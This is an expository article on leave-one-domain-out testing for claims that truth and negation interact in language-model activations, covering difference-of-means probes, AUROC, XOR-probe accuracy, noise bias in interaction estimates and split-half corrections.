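# Leave-one-domain-out testing for claims about interactions in language-model representations

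## Activations, probes, domains and held-out tests

Leave-one-domain-out testing checks whether a pattern in a language model's internal activity holds outside the subject areas where researchers found it. Researchers fit the pattern on sentences from every area except one, score it on the area they left out, and repeat this for each area. Here the pattern is an interaction, which means that the effect of one property of a sentence, such as its truth, depends on another property, such as whether the sentence contains "not". Claims about interactions often rest on a few dozen sentences about a handful of topics, so researchers can easily mistake a fact about the topics for a fact about the model. No paper seems to be devoted to using this test for interactions. Its methods come from studies that decompose activations, studies that hold out topics for ordinary probes, and statistics.

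### From a sentence to a list of numbers

A large language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer of the model then adds its output to these lists, and the running total is called the "residual stream". The list at a given layer and token position is an activation. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, fed short statements one at a time to Meta's LLaMA3-8B and recorded the activation, a vector of 4,096 numbers, after layer 12 at the last token.

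The last token is used because, in models of this type, a position can draw only on itself and the positions before it, so the end of the sentence is where information from the whole sentence can be combined. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) gives this reason. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, also had experimental grounds. They ran a model on a false statement (Chicago is in Canada) and replaced its activations, one position and layer at a time, with those from a run on a true statement (Toronto is in Canada). Replacements at the end of the statement were among those that pushed the model towards answering "TRUE". The exact position still matters, however. True and false statements separated at the full stop, but at the last word the activations sometimes clustered by the word itself, so that statements ending in "China" were grouped together whether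 they were true or not.

Researchers also have to choose which layer's activations to use. Bürger and colleagues chose layer 12 because the activations for true and false statements are furthest apart there, relative to the spread within each group.

### Directions and probes

A direction is a vector of length one in the space of activations. Multiplying an activation by it number by number and adding up the products (the dot product) gives a score: how far the activation reaches along that direction. The simplest way to get a direction for truth is the difference of means. Average the activations of the true sentences, average those of the false ones, subtract, and rescale to length one:

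$$d = \frac{\mu^{+} - \mu^{-}}{\lVert \mu^{+} - \mu^{-} \rVert}, \qquad \text{score}(x) = d \cdot x.$$

Suppose activations had two numbers instead of 4,096, and that the true sentences averaged (3, 2) and the false ones (0, −2). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). A new sentence with activation (2, 1) scores 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0. The two averages score 3.4 and −1.6, with a midpoint of 0.9, so the new sentence falls on the true side.

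A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a property from activations. A linear probe uses a dot product like the one above, plus a threshold if the answer has to be yes or no. Besides the difference of means, a common way to find the probe's direction is logistic regression, which searches for the weights that best separate the training examples. The two methods can give different directions. Marks and Tegmark point out that if the sentences also vary in a second feature, whose direction is not at right angles to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction to reduce the interference. With only a few dozen sentences and 4,096 numbers for each, logistic regression can almost always separate the training sentences perfectly, even if the labels were assigned by tossing a coin, so success on the training data is no evidence that the probe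 has found the property.

According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes on image-recognition networks, and Azaria and Mitchell applied the idea to the truth of statements in 2023. Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that such truth probes failed on negated statements. The probes had picked up something that correlated with truth in the training sentences but not in the negated ones.

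Sometimes the wording of the statements is enough to explain a probe's accuracy. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained lexical baselines on published collections of true/false statements. These are classifiers that use only the letter and word sequences of the statements, with no language model involved. They did about as well as guessing on most of the collections, but reached 99% accuracy on statements of the form "x is larger than y", with the numbers spelled out. A probe that scores 99% on the activations for those statements therefore provides very little evidence about the model.

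### Reading an AUROC

The usual measure of how well a score separates two groups is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, a medical review, describes it as the probability that a randomly drawn ill person has a higher test value than a randomly drawn healthy one. For sentences, it is the fraction of all pairs of one true and one false sentence in which the true one scores higher. Four true and four false sentences make 16 pairs, so if the true sentence scores higher in 14 of them, the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875. A value of 1 means that every true sentence scores higher than every false one, and 0.5 is chance level.

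This requires no threshold, which helps when a researcher moves from one topic to another. The activations for a new topic may all sit higher along the direction than those for the old topics. A cut-off from the old topics would then classify every new sentence as true, even if the true sentences in the new topic all sat above the false ones.

An AUROC below 0.5 means that false sentences tend to score higher than true ones. Changing the sign of every score turns an AUROC of 0.1 into 0.9. In medicine, people treat a value below 0.5 as a mistake. *Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis* tells clinicians to correct the direction of the test, and *Robust assignment of cancer subtypes from expression data* uses the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC as the measure of performance. Neither correction is appropriate here, because someone who claims that a pattern takes the same form in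 a new topic also predicts its sign. Flipping the sign after seeing the answers would count a failed prediction as a success.

An AUROC well below 0.5 can be informative. Bürger and colleagues found a direction with an AUROC close to 1 on affirmed statements and close to 0 on negated ones. It separates true from false very well in both groups, but in opposite orders, so pooling them would give a middling AUROC and hide the separation. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained a probe on statements that followed an instruction to play a dishonest person, and they labeled the true statements as lies because these went against what the user expected. The probe's AUROC on ordinary true and false statements was about 0.28, probably because of the inverted labels. However, a value slightly below 0.5 on eight sentences may be only noise.

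### Forty-eight sentences

The statements of Bürger and colleagues cover six topics: the locations of cities, the English meanings of Spanish words, the symbols of chemical elements, the classes of animals, the home countries of inventors, and assorted scientific facts. Inserting "not" gave them a negated version of each. Cut this collection down to one fact per topic and the result is a small experiment with two factors, a factor being a property that the experimenter varies. A sentence is true or false, and it is affirmed or negated. Each combination is a cell. With two wordings per cell and six topics, there are 4 × 2 × 6 = 48 sentences. These are the eight for cities:

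| Cell | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| True, affirmed | The city of Bhopal is in India. | Bhopal is a city in India. |
| False, affirmed | The city of Bhopal is in Peru. | Bhopal is a city in Peru. |
| True, negated | The city of Bhopal is not in Peru. | Bhopal is not a city in Peru. |
| False, negated | The city of Bhopal is not in India. | Bhopal is not a city in India. |

No single word identifies the true sentences, since "not", "India" and "Peru" each occur in one true cell and one false cell. But "India" occurs in the true affirmed and false negated sentences, and testing whether the effect of truth depends on negation means comparing those two cells with the other two. Within this topic, a mere difference between "India" and "Peru" in the activations would therefore look like an interaction between truth and negation. The sentences about animals mention neither country,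 which is the reason to test on them.

### What to hold out

Cross-validation is the standard way to test on unseen data when the dataset is fixed. Researchers divide the data into parts called folds, train on all but one, test on the remaining one, and repeat until they have tested on every fold. Ying and colleagues used five folds. Marks and Tegmark used a simpler method. Within a dataset, they trained on a random 80% and tested on the other 20%. For transfer, they tested on the whole of a different dataset.

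The arithmetic is the same however the sentences are split into folds, but the split determines which claim is being tested. A random split of the 48 sentences can put "Bhopal is a city in India" in the test fold and "The city of Bhopal is in India" in the training set. The probe can then get the test sentence right just by matching it to a fact that was in its training data.

| Held out | What training still shares with the test | What a good score supports |
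|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | Often the same fact in its other wording | The pattern holds for more sentences like these |
| One wording | All the facts and names | The pattern survives rephrasing |
| Names | The topic and its sentence template | The pattern is not tied to particular names |
| A domain | The design, the word "not", perhaps the template | The pattern carries over to a new subject |
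| A whole dataset | Possibly just the language | The pattern carries over to material that differs in several ways at once |

The 48 sentences cannot distinguish the third row from the fourth. Each topic has only one fact, so holding out a topic also holds out its names. Distinguishing the two rows would require several cities, several animals and so on.

Clinical datasets often contain many records from each patient, so medical statisticians have already debated whether to hold out single records or whole patients. In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb and colleagues (2017) sorted published studies by which of the two they had held out. M. A. Little, who reviewed that paper, argues in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies*, as they do, that a complex predictor can learn to identify the patient and, from that, whether the patient is ill.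 If the same patients appear in training and test, the error looks smaller than it will be in use, where every patient is new. The same concern applies when training and test data share topics.

*Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (Shlomi, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the gap between performance on familiar and held-out data can be. It studies text embeddings in planning puzzles rather than truth probing, but it covers an unusually complete range of test conditions. The system had to pick a puzzle's next state from 128 candidates. The right state was among its first five guesses 99.7% of the time when the test moves came from problems it had trained on, 54.6% on new problems in a familiar type of puzzle, and 6.6% on new types of puzzle. Random guessing would give 3.9%.

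Changing the dataset can remove lexical cues to whether a statement is true. Garg's wording classifier, trained on number comparisons ("larger than" and "smaller than" together), fell to chance (49%) on Spanish translations, while the probes that Marks and Tegmark had trained on activations reached 97%, so wording cannot explain the probes' transfer. But changing the dataset can also reverse a lexical cue. When Garg trained the classifier on "larger than" alone and tested it on "smaller than", it got every sentence wrong, because putting the larger number first makes a "larger than" sentence true and a "smaller than" sentence false. The activation probe for the 13-billion-parameter model scored only 7% on the same transfer, so it is hard to argue that the probe had learned a notion of truth.

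Test data can also leak through the choice of settings, which is easy to miss. A score is held out only if its domain played no part in the fitting or in any choice of settings. Ying and colleagues chose their layer, probe type and token-averaging method based on performance across five kinds of truth. This is reasonable for tuning a detector, but the transfer scores among those five kinds come from data that helped to choose the settings.

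### Where one domain ends

A semantic domain is a subject area from which an experimenter draws sentences, such as cities or animals. Neither the model nor the language fixes its boundaries, so the experimenter has to choose them. Five of the six topics above are narrow, and the sixth, scientific facts, is a mixture of many. The cities and inventors topics overlap because the sentences in both place something in a country ("Galileo Galilei lived in Italy"). When cities are held out, the training set therefore still contains similar sentences about inventors. Merging the two into a single "geography" domain would leave five domains and make the test harder.

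Other authors define domains differently. For Ying and colleagues, a domain is a kind of truth, such as truth by definition, truth within a fiction or ethical truth. A forum post by mishajw, *How well do truth probes generalise?*, treats each of 18 whole datasets as a unit, from film reviews to number comparisons. It reports that 36% of probes from the middle and later layers recovered more than 80% of the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the target dataset. (Guessing on a two-way question already recovers at least half of that accuracy, so the bar is lower than it sounds.) *Rift* (2026) uses "semantic domain" in the sense meant here, and its domains are geography, science and history. A deception probe trained on one of the three got an AUROC of 1.000 on each of the others. But the deceptive prompts in all three domains followed one template, which the probe may have learnt, and the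 paper says that a stricter test would change the format of the deception.

So "it generalises across domains" means little unless one knows which data were held out of training. The domains also have to be defined before anyone looks at the scores, because six topics can be merged and split in many ways, and some of these will make the result look better than it is. For the 48 sentences, the domains are the six topics, and the claim to be tested is that truth and negation interact in the activations, and that they do so in the same way in topics not yet examined.

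## What an interaction in activations is

Measuring an interaction between truth and negation requires only adding and subtracting the average activations of the four cells. Interpreting the result is harder because noise and ordinary network operations also produce interactions.

### Splitting four averages into four parts

Let a be +1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones, let b be +1 for affirmed sentences and −1 for negated ones, and let h(a,b) be the average activation in a cell. Then

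$$h(a,b) = \mu + aA + bB + abI.$$

The vector μ is the average of the four cells. A is half the main effect of truth, which is the change from false to true, averaged over affirmed and negated sentences. B is half the main effect of affirming a sentence rather than negating it. I is the interaction vector, the part of the cell averages that the two main effects added together do not explain. A and I are both sums of the same four averages with different signs (B follows the same pattern):

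$$A = \frac{h(+,+) + h(+,-) - h(-,+) - h(-,-)}{4}, \qquad I = \frac{h(+,+) - h(+,-) - h(-,+) + h(-,-)}{4}.$$

The equation uses four unknown vectors to fit four averages, so it fits any data perfectly. A researcher who reports an interaction is claiming that I is not zero.

Here is an example with activations of two numbers:

| Cell | a | b | ab | Average activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, affirmed | + | + | + | (5, 6) |
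| True, negated | + | − | − | (3, 0) |
| False, affirmed | − | + | − | (1, 2) |
| False, negated | − | − | + | (3, 4) |

The first coordinate of I is (5 − 3 − 1 + 3)/4 = 1 and the second is (6 − 0 − 2 + 4)/4 = 2, so I = (1, 2). In the same way, μ = (3, 3), A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1).

If I were zero, the four points would form a parallelogram, since the step from false to true would be the same with or without "not". Any corner could then be calculated from the other three. In the example, this calculation gives (1, 2) + (3, 0) − (3, 4) = (1, −2) for the true affirmed cell. The actual average is (5, 6), which differs from the calculated value by (4, 8), or 4I.

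Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, measures interactions by the size of this miss. Xu's two factors are the persona that a prompt asks a model to adopt (Warren Buffett, say) and the task it sets (a haiku about Monday mornings). Each combination needs four prompts: a baseline persona with a baseline task (BB), the new persona alone (XB), the new task alone (BY), and both together (XY). Writing Δ for the change from the baseline prompt, the formula is

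$$\text{Inter} = \Delta_{XY} - \Delta_X - \Delta_Y = h_{XY} - h_{XB} - h_{BY} + h_{BB} = 4I.$$

The raw length of an interaction means little without something to compare it with. One common yardstick is the share of energy, where "energy" just means squared length:

$$\eta_I = \frac{\lVert I \rVert^2}{\lVert A \rVert^2 + \lVert B \rVert^2 + \lVert I \rVert^2}.$$

In the example this is 5/(1 + 1 + 5), or 71%. Xu instead divides the length of Inter by the length of Δ for the joint prompt. The two numbers are not interchangeable. The joint change is 2(A + B), so if A, B and I are equally long and at right angles to each other, the share of energy is 33% while Xu's ratio is 1.41. A large ratio also need not mean a large effect on the model's output. Xu found that the length of the interaction did not predict how much the output changed when the additive prediction replaced the real activation.

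### When the two effects point in opposing directions

The effect of truth among affirmed sentences is the true affirmed average minus the false affirmed one. Substituting the decomposition gives

$$h(+,+) - h(-,+) = 2(A + I), \qquad h(+,-) - h(-,-) = 2(A - I),$$

where the second difference is the effect of truth among negated sentences. The dot product of the two is 4(|A|² − |I|²), which is negative exactly when I is longer than A. In the example, truth moves the average by (4, 4) among affirmed sentences and by (0, −4) among negated ones. The dot product is −16, and the angle between the two arrows is 135 degrees. So "opposing" means more than a right angle apart, and the effects need not be exact opposites.

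A difference-of-means truth probe fitted only on affirmed sentences has the direction of A + I. When I is longer than A, this probe scores true negated sentences lower on average than false ones, and its AUROC on negated sentences will normally fall below 0.5. Bürger and colleagues found a direction with an AUROC close to 1 on affirmed statements and close to 0 on negated ones. Such a direction can exist only if there is a sizeable interaction along it.

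Shu (2026), in *Shared Relations, Specific Choices*, measured the share of energy and the angle between the two effects in three small models. The prompts stated facts such as "Lina is red and Niko is blue" and then asked about one of the two. The factors were the two colours, so ab is +1 when the colours match and −1 when they differ. The interaction is therefore the contrast between matching and differing colours. The angle between the two effects of one colour is given as a cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

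| Model | Interaction share, early layer | Interaction share, middle layer | Measured cosines, middle layer (first colour, second colour) | Cosine implied by the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 9% | 49% | −0.38, −0.26 | −0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22% | 82% | −0.82, −0.81 | −0.81 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9% | 65% | −0.60, −0.60 | −0.58 |

The last column is not from Shu. If A and B are equally long and both at right angles to I, an interaction with a share η of the energy gives a cosine of (1 − 3η)/(1 + η), so the effects oppose each other when the interaction has more than a third of the energy. The measured cosines are close to this, which suggests that in these prompts the interaction has its own direction and is not a scaled copy of either main effect. But the size of the interaction depended heavily on the material. When Shu varied grammatical number instead of colours, the interaction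 had less than 10% of the energy at every depth sampled, and the cosines stayed positive.

Fitting one truth probe on affirmed sentences and another on negated ones, then comparing their accuracies, can miss an interaction. Penny, Sambrook and Renoult (2026) explain why in *Testing for interactions in multivariate data*. They write about EEG recordings of brain activity, where this comparison is standard practice, and call it a "difference of accuracies" test. Suppose that one drug works better for young patients and another works better for old patients by the same amount. A classifier can tell the drugs apart equally well in both groups, so the accuracies are equal even though age reverses which drug works better.

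The decomposition shows that this comparison can miss an interaction of any size. The squared lengths of the two effects differ by 16 A·I, so the effects are equally long whenever A and I are at right angles. Separate probes will then be about equally accurate, unless the noise is larger in some directions than in others. Penny and colleagues accept positive results from the test, since a real difference in accuracy must come from a difference in the underlying patterns, but they call negative results "uninterpretable". They propose classifying differences instead. For the sentences about Bhopal, this would mean subtracting the activation of each false sentence from that of its true counterpart, and checking whether a classifier can tell the affirmed differences from the negated ones.

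### Exclusive-or probes and the 75% trap

Many claims about interactions come from probes for the exclusive or (XOR) of two properties, which holds when exactly one of them is present. For "the sentence is true" and "the sentence contains 'not'", the XOR holds in the true affirmed cell and the false negated cell, the two cells where ab = +1. The average activation is μ + I for this class and μ − I for the other. The direction of a difference-of-means probe for the XOR is therefore the interaction vector I, rescaled to length one.

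If there is no interaction, truth and affirmation contribute separately to the score along any direction. Being true adds α and being false subtracts α, while being affirmed adds β and not being affirmed subtracts β. Measured from their common centre, the XOR cells therefore score α + β and −(α + β), and the other two score α − β and −(α − β). Both classes are symmetric around that centre, so an XOR example scores above a non-XOR example in exactly half of the pairs, and the AUROC is 0.5. This remains true with noise, as long as the noise has the same distribution in every cell.

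Accuracy behaves differently. Set α and β to 1, and the scores are:

| Cell | XOR class? | Score | Classified as XOR if the score is above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, affirmed | Yes | 2 | Yes (correct) |
| True, negated | No | 0 | No (correct) |
| False, affirmed | No | 0 | No (correct) |
| False, negated | Yes | −2 | No (wrong) |

Three of the four cells are correct, so with equal numbers of sentences in each cell the accuracy is 75% even though the interaction is exactly zero. Again assuming the same noise everywhere, a linear probe cannot exceed 75% without an interaction. An XOR probe's accuracy is therefore evidence of an interaction only if it is above 75%, not if it is 65% or 70%.

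The forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* claims that linear probes can read the XOR of two properties, such as whether a statement begins with "Alice:" and whether it contains "not", from a language model's activations, even when the model has no apparent use for the combination. One commenter tried to replicate this with the Alice label and the sentiment of Amazon reviews. Probes for the separate properties exceeded 90% accuracy, but the XOR probe reached 75% at best. Another commenter pointed out that a probe gets about 75% just by computing an ordinary "or", and reported that a very small model, Pythia-70m, did better than this only in its last layer and at one point in training. Apart from that exception, neither the Amazon result nor the Pythia-70m results require an interaction. The post's own experiments with a 13-billion-parameter model do require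 an interaction, because XOR accuracy was near-perfect.

A reason for accuracies below 50% came up in the same discussion. The statements about cities were balanced, so the word "India" was uncorrelated with truth in the full set. But a random 80% of the statements might contain too many true ones about India, in which case the other 20% must contain too few. A probe that learns to associate "India" with truth from the 80% will do worse than guessing on the 20%. With a small balanced set of stimuli, the expected accuracy of a useless probe can therefore be below 50%.

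### Why some interaction almost always turns up

Suppose that a researcher has avoided these traps and finds an interaction that is clearly not zero. That is still a weak result, because a network can easily produce one from inputs that have none. Many networks contain units called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Feed the sum a + b into one. The inputs for the four cells are 2, 0, 0 and −2, which is perfectly additive. The outputs are 2, 0, 0 and 0, so A, B and I are all 0.5 and the interaction has a third of the energy. (Adding 2 to the input keeps it from going below zero, and the interaction disappears.)

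Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, looked for this effect in small networks whose training data they controlled. They built artificial languages from 60 word forms, four word classes and 400 contexts. They added up contributions from the form, the class and the context, then converted the total into next-word probabilities. In some of the languages, they included a contribution from the particular combination of form and class. They trained networks with a single hidden layer on each language and decomposed the hidden activations as described above, with 60 × 4 cells in place of 2 × 2.

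In the languages without any contribution from the combination, the authors' test still detected an interaction in 45% of runs with ReLU networks, though its false alarm rate should be about 5%. On made-up activations with no interaction, the rate was about 5%, so the extra interactions must come from the networks. They were small, with a median share of 0.56% in the widest networks. They cannot occur in networks without ReLUs, because a linear function of a sum is again a sum.

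Attention may have the same effect. A commenter on the XOR post suggested, without testing it, that when two properties rely on some of the same attention heads (the components that copy information between positions), they compete for those heads. The activation for one property would then differ slightly depending on whether the other is present. If that difference is systematic, an XOR probe can detect it even though the model doesn't use the XOR.

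Near the output, an interaction can also come from the prediction itself. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences that followed hidden rules, such as a table of how likely each symbol is to follow each other symbol. The right prediction depends jointly on the rule and the current symbol. They prove that, under certain conditions, two more transformer blocks can produce a good prediction from a mid-network activation that is just the sum of one vector for the rule and one for the symbol. The interaction then arises in those later blocks. Similarly, an interaction between truth and negation in a late layer might be part of how the model computes its next token, even if no earlier layer represents the two properties jointly.

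Rescaling can also create or remove an interaction. Between layers, many models divide each activation by its size, a step known as RMSNorm. The cell averages (3, 3), (3, 1), (1, 3) and (1, 1), in the same order as in the earlier tables, have no interaction. After each is divided by its length, the interaction has about 3% of the energy. The points (4, 3), (4, −3), (−4, 3) and (−4, −3) are additive and all have length 5. Doubling the first to (8, 6) creates an interaction, and dividing every point by its length removes it. Xu suggests that this may be why a large interaction can have little influence on later layers, but did not test the idea.

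Dividing each dimension by a fixed number, such as its standard deviation over all the sentences, is less drastic. It cannot create or remove an interaction, but it can change the share and the angles. Houghton and colleagues rescale language-model activations this way because a few dimensions have such large values that they would otherwise dominate. In Pythia 1.4B, rescaling hardly changed the share of the interaction between words and word classes (from 23.8% to 24.2%), but it reduced the share of the class effect from 12.4% to 8.6%.

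### How noise inflates the measure

Even a model with no interaction whatsoever will appear to have one, since a squared length is never negative and noise can only push it up on average. The size of this bias is easy to work out. Suppose each sentence's activation differs from the true average of its cell by independent noise with variance σ² in each of d dimensions. Averaging n sentences reduces the variance to σ²/n. The estimate of I adds four such averages, with plus or minus signs, and divides by 4, so its noise variance in each dimension is 4 × (σ²/n)/16, or σ²/(4n). Summing over the dimensions gives

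$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat I \rVert^2 = \lVert I \rVert^2 + \frac{d\sigma^2}{4n}.$$

With the 48 sentences, 12 in each cell, activations of 4,096 numbers, and σ² equal to 1, the bias is 4,096/48, or about 85. If A and B each have length 5 and I is zero, truth is very easy to read, because the true and false averages are 10 standard deviations apart along A. But the expected squared lengths of the estimates are 25 + 85 for A, the same for B, and 85 for I, so the interaction appears to have about 28% of the energy. Within a single topic, with two sentences per cell, the figure is 32%. Getting it below 5% would take about 350 sentences per cell. The actual bias is probably larger than the formula gives, because two wordings of the same fact are not independent.

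Comparing the measured share with zero is therefore pointless. Pure noise gives about a third.

The remedy is to estimate the interaction twice from separate data. Houghton and colleagues split the observations in each cell into two halves, calculate an interaction vector from each, and take the dot product of the two in place of the squared length. If e₁ and e₂ are the errors of the two estimates,

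$$(I + e_1)\cdot(I + e_2) = \lVert I \rVert^2 + I\cdot e_1 + I\cdot e_2 + e_1\cdot e_2.$$

The errors come from different observations, so the last three terms average to zero, leaving only |I|². A single result can be too high or too low, or even negative. For the 48 sentences with no interaction, the results would scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of about 2.7, whereas the uncorrected measure would scatter around 85.

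Houghton and colleagues checked the correction on simulated activations. With 24 observations per cell and a true share of 10%, the median estimate was 10.07%. It barely changed when they raised the noise to fifty times the variance between cells. Individual estimates still vary. With a true share of zero and 10 observations per cell, one estimate in twenty was above 6.4%.

Brain researchers use the same idea. *Prospective motion correction improves the sensitivity of fMRI pattern decoding* cross-validates the difference between two conditions because noise biases the distances between patterns upwards. *Abstract choice representations during stable choice-response associations*, a study of magnetic brain recordings, takes the dot product of contrasts from separate training and test data and adjusts it for the noise.

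Splitting the data removes only errors that differ between the halves. If both halves contain sentences about Bhopal, any difference between the activations for "India" and "Peru" appears in both estimates, and the dot product includes it as if it were an interaction.

### Words and word classes in six language models

The most thorough use of this method on real language models is also by Houghton and colleagues. Their factors are the word and its class. "Walk", for example, can be a noun or a verb. If M(i,c) is the average activation of word i in class c, then

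$$M(i,c) = \mu + \alpha(i) + \beta(c) + \gamma(i,c).$$

Here α(i) is what the word's uses have in common, β(c) is what words in the class have in common, and γ(i,c) is the interaction, which contains whatever is specific to "walk" as a verb. The data cover 78 words that occur as both nouns and verbs and 49 nouns that occur as both subjects and objects, each at least ten times in each role, in collections of annotated English text. The models were three sizes each of BabyLM, trained on about as much text as a child might encounter, and Pythia, trained on a far larger corpus.

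The table shows the sizes of the interaction at the final layer. The "share of energy" columns compare γ with α and β, and the "all variation" columns also count differences between individual occurrences of a word in the same role.

| Model | Noun/verb: share of energy | Noun/verb: share of all variation | Subject/object: share of energy | Subject/object: share of all variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
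| BabyLM 125M | 9.9% | 4.2% | 4.7% | 1.9% |
| BabyLM 350M | 12.6% | 4.7% | 6.0% | 2.2% |
| BabyLM 1.3B | 10.8% | 3.2% | 6.7% | 1.9% |
| Pythia 160M | 23.5% | 7.5% | 9.4% | 3.1% |
| Pythia 410M | 24.8% | 7.6% | 8.8% | 2.9% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24.6% | 6.8% | 9.4% | 2.8% |

The word accounts for most of the energy everywhere, between 66% and 90%. For nouns and verbs, the interaction is larger than the class effect in all six models, so the effect of class is less uniform across words than the notion of a "verb direction" might suggest. The interaction is under 1% before the first layer, as expected, because the model has not yet combined the word with its context. It then grows with depth.

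The split-half correction accounts for noise, so the most likely alternative explanation is context. "Walk" follows different words as a noun and as a verb, and its activation might only reflect those words. A linear map that predicts an activation from the one before it, fitted only on words outside the study, could account for between 8% and 21% of the interaction at the deepest layer. A more flexible, nonlinear map changed these figures by at most 3 percentage points. Most of the interaction therefore seems to depend on the word itself. It remains unclear whether the model uses the interaction, because the artificial networks readily produced interactions that their language did not contain.

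The authors then tested whether γ contains information about the class. They removed the shared noun–verb direction from every activation and trained a separate probe for each word to distinguish its noun uses from its verb uses. Average accuracy was 90% in the largest BabyLM model and 94% in the largest Pythia model. For subjects and objects, the averages were 80% and 84%. With shuffled labels, accuracy was 50% to 52%. The classes were balanced and this was not an XOR task, so chance is 50% here.

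However, each of these probes works within a single word. The test data are new occurrences of "walk", and the probe was trained on other occurrences of "walk" in both classes. High accuracy means that the two uses of "walk" differ reliably, but it does not test whether the same difference would appear in a word that was not used in training. There is reason to expect that it would not, because the decomposition assigns everything the words have in common to β. The remainder, γ, averages to zero over the words by construction. Once the shared direction is removed, the nouns and the verbs have the same average activation, so a difference-of-means probe trained on all the words together would find no direction.

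## How an interaction can belong to some domains only

Part of an interaction can be specific to one topic, just as part of it can be specific to one word. Truth and negation might interact strongly in sentences about cities but not at all in sentences about animals. An average over both topics would still show an interaction, and a researcher who looked only at the average would mistake it for a general property of the model.

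### The shared part and the rest

Let I(d) be the interaction vector calculated from the four cells of domain d alone. It is the sum of two parts:

$$I(d) = I + J(d).$$

The shared interaction, I, is the average of I(d) over the population of all domains that the claim covers, such as every topic about which one can state simple facts. The domain-specific interaction, J(d), is I(d) minus I, so it averages to zero over that population. "This model represents truth and negation jointly" is a claim about I, but the researcher has only six topics from which to estimate I.

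Suppose I(d) is (6, 0) for cities and (0, 0) for the other five topics, and hardly any other topic in the population has an interaction either. Then I is practically zero, yet the average over the six topics is (1, 0), the same as if every topic had an interaction of (1, 0). Predicting each topic's interaction from the average of the other five distinguishes these cases. The predictions are all correct if every topic has the same interaction. If only cities have one, all six are wrong, because the prediction is (0, 0) for cities and (1.2, 0) for each other topic.

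In general, the pooled estimate from D domains is

$$\hat I = I + \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d} J(d) + \text{noise}.$$

If the domains are independent draws from the population and τ² is the average squared length of J(d), the middle term has an expected squared length of τ²/D. With six topics, it is typically 41% as long as a single J(d). Writing more sentences about the same six topics reduces the noise but not this term. Getting it down to 10% would take 100 topics.

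The split-half correction does not remove it either if both halves contain all six topics. The dot product then comes out at |I|² + τ²/6 on average. With two different domains d and d′, however, the domain-specific parts are unrelated, and

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,I(d)\cdot I(d')\,] = \lVert I \rVert^2.$$

This is the statistical reason for testing on a held-out topic. The argument assumes that the topics are unrelated, which is doubtful for six hand-picked topics. Cities and inventors both involve countries, so their domain-specific parts may be similar, and each would then help predict the other. A confound that acts the same way in every topic also becomes part of I, and testing on a held-out topic can't reveal it.

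### How the sentences themselves produce it

The most obvious source of J(d) is vocabulary, such as the difference between "India" and "Peru" in the sentences about Bhopal. If each word simply adds its own vector to the activation, the interaction for cities contains half the difference between the two vectors. The main effects contain none of it, because the balanced design puts the words' whole effect into the interaction. For animals, the interaction instead contains half the difference between the vectors for, say, "mammal" and "fish", and there is no reason to expect that difference to point in the same direction.

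A word that appears in only one cell distorts the interaction less, but it also distorts A and B. If the researcher had written "not in Chile" in the true negated sentences to avoid repeating "Peru", a quarter of the effect of "Chile" would go into each of A, B and I, with a plus or a minus sign. A better remedy is to add a second city that swaps the roles of the countries. For Arequipa, "Peru" is the right answer and "India" can be the wrong one, so averaging over the two cities cancels the word effects. The 48 sentences have only one fact per topic, so the word effects remain.

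Plausibility can differ between topics too. "The city of Bhopal is in Peru" is an unlikely sentence, but "Gold has the symbol Go" looks reasonable to anyone who doesn't know the right symbol. Suppose the activations contain a component for how surprising a sentence is. If false sentences are equally surprising with and without "not", this component contributes to the main effect of truth. But if the false affirmed sentence about Bhopal is especially surprising and the one about gold is not, cities will show an interaction that elements lack.

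Negation also reads more naturally in some topics than in others. "A whale is not a fish" corrects a common mistake, and many books contain something like it. "Bhopal is not a city in Peru" denies something nobody believed. If both negated sentences in a topic are equally odd, the oddness becomes part of the main effect of negation for that topic. But "A whale is not a mammal" is odd while "A whale is not a fish" is familiar, and this difference between the two negated sentences produces an interaction.

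Unequal cell sizes can create a pooled interaction even when I(d) is zero in every topic. Suppose the researcher discards both false negated sentences about cities. That cell then averages over five topics, while the other three cells average over six. If the activations for cities differ from those for the other topics by some vector, one twenty-fourth of that vector appears in the pooled interaction. Even that fraction can matter, because the difference between two topics can be many times larger than the effect of truth. Calculating I(d) within each topic before averaging removes the error, because whatever is common to all four cells of a topic then cancels. For cities, the researcher couldn't calculate I(d) until someone replaced the missing sentences.

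### When the model multiplies a property by the domain

Careful writing would not remove J(d) altogether, because the model itself may treat the same property differently in different domains. The forum post about XORs contains an argument that this should happen almost everywhere. For truth and a domain such as geography, it has four premises:

1. The model has a direction for truth and a direction for whether a sentence is about geography.
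2. It also has a direction for the product of the two, which is +1 for true sentences about geography and for false sentences about anything else, and −1 for the rest.
3. All the training sentences are about geography. Among them the product is the same as truth, so a probe has no reason to prefer one to the other and uses both.
4. The two directions are at right angles and the activations vary equally along them, so the probe gives them equal weight.

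Outside geography, the product changes sign. Half of the probe's score is then right and the other half is wrong, so the two cancel and the probe does no better than guessing. The same argument applies to any property that is constant in the training data and different in the test data, so a sentiment probe trained on film reviews should fail completely on product reviews. But probes often do transfer between datasets, so at least one premise must be too strong, which is why the post presents the argument as a puzzle.

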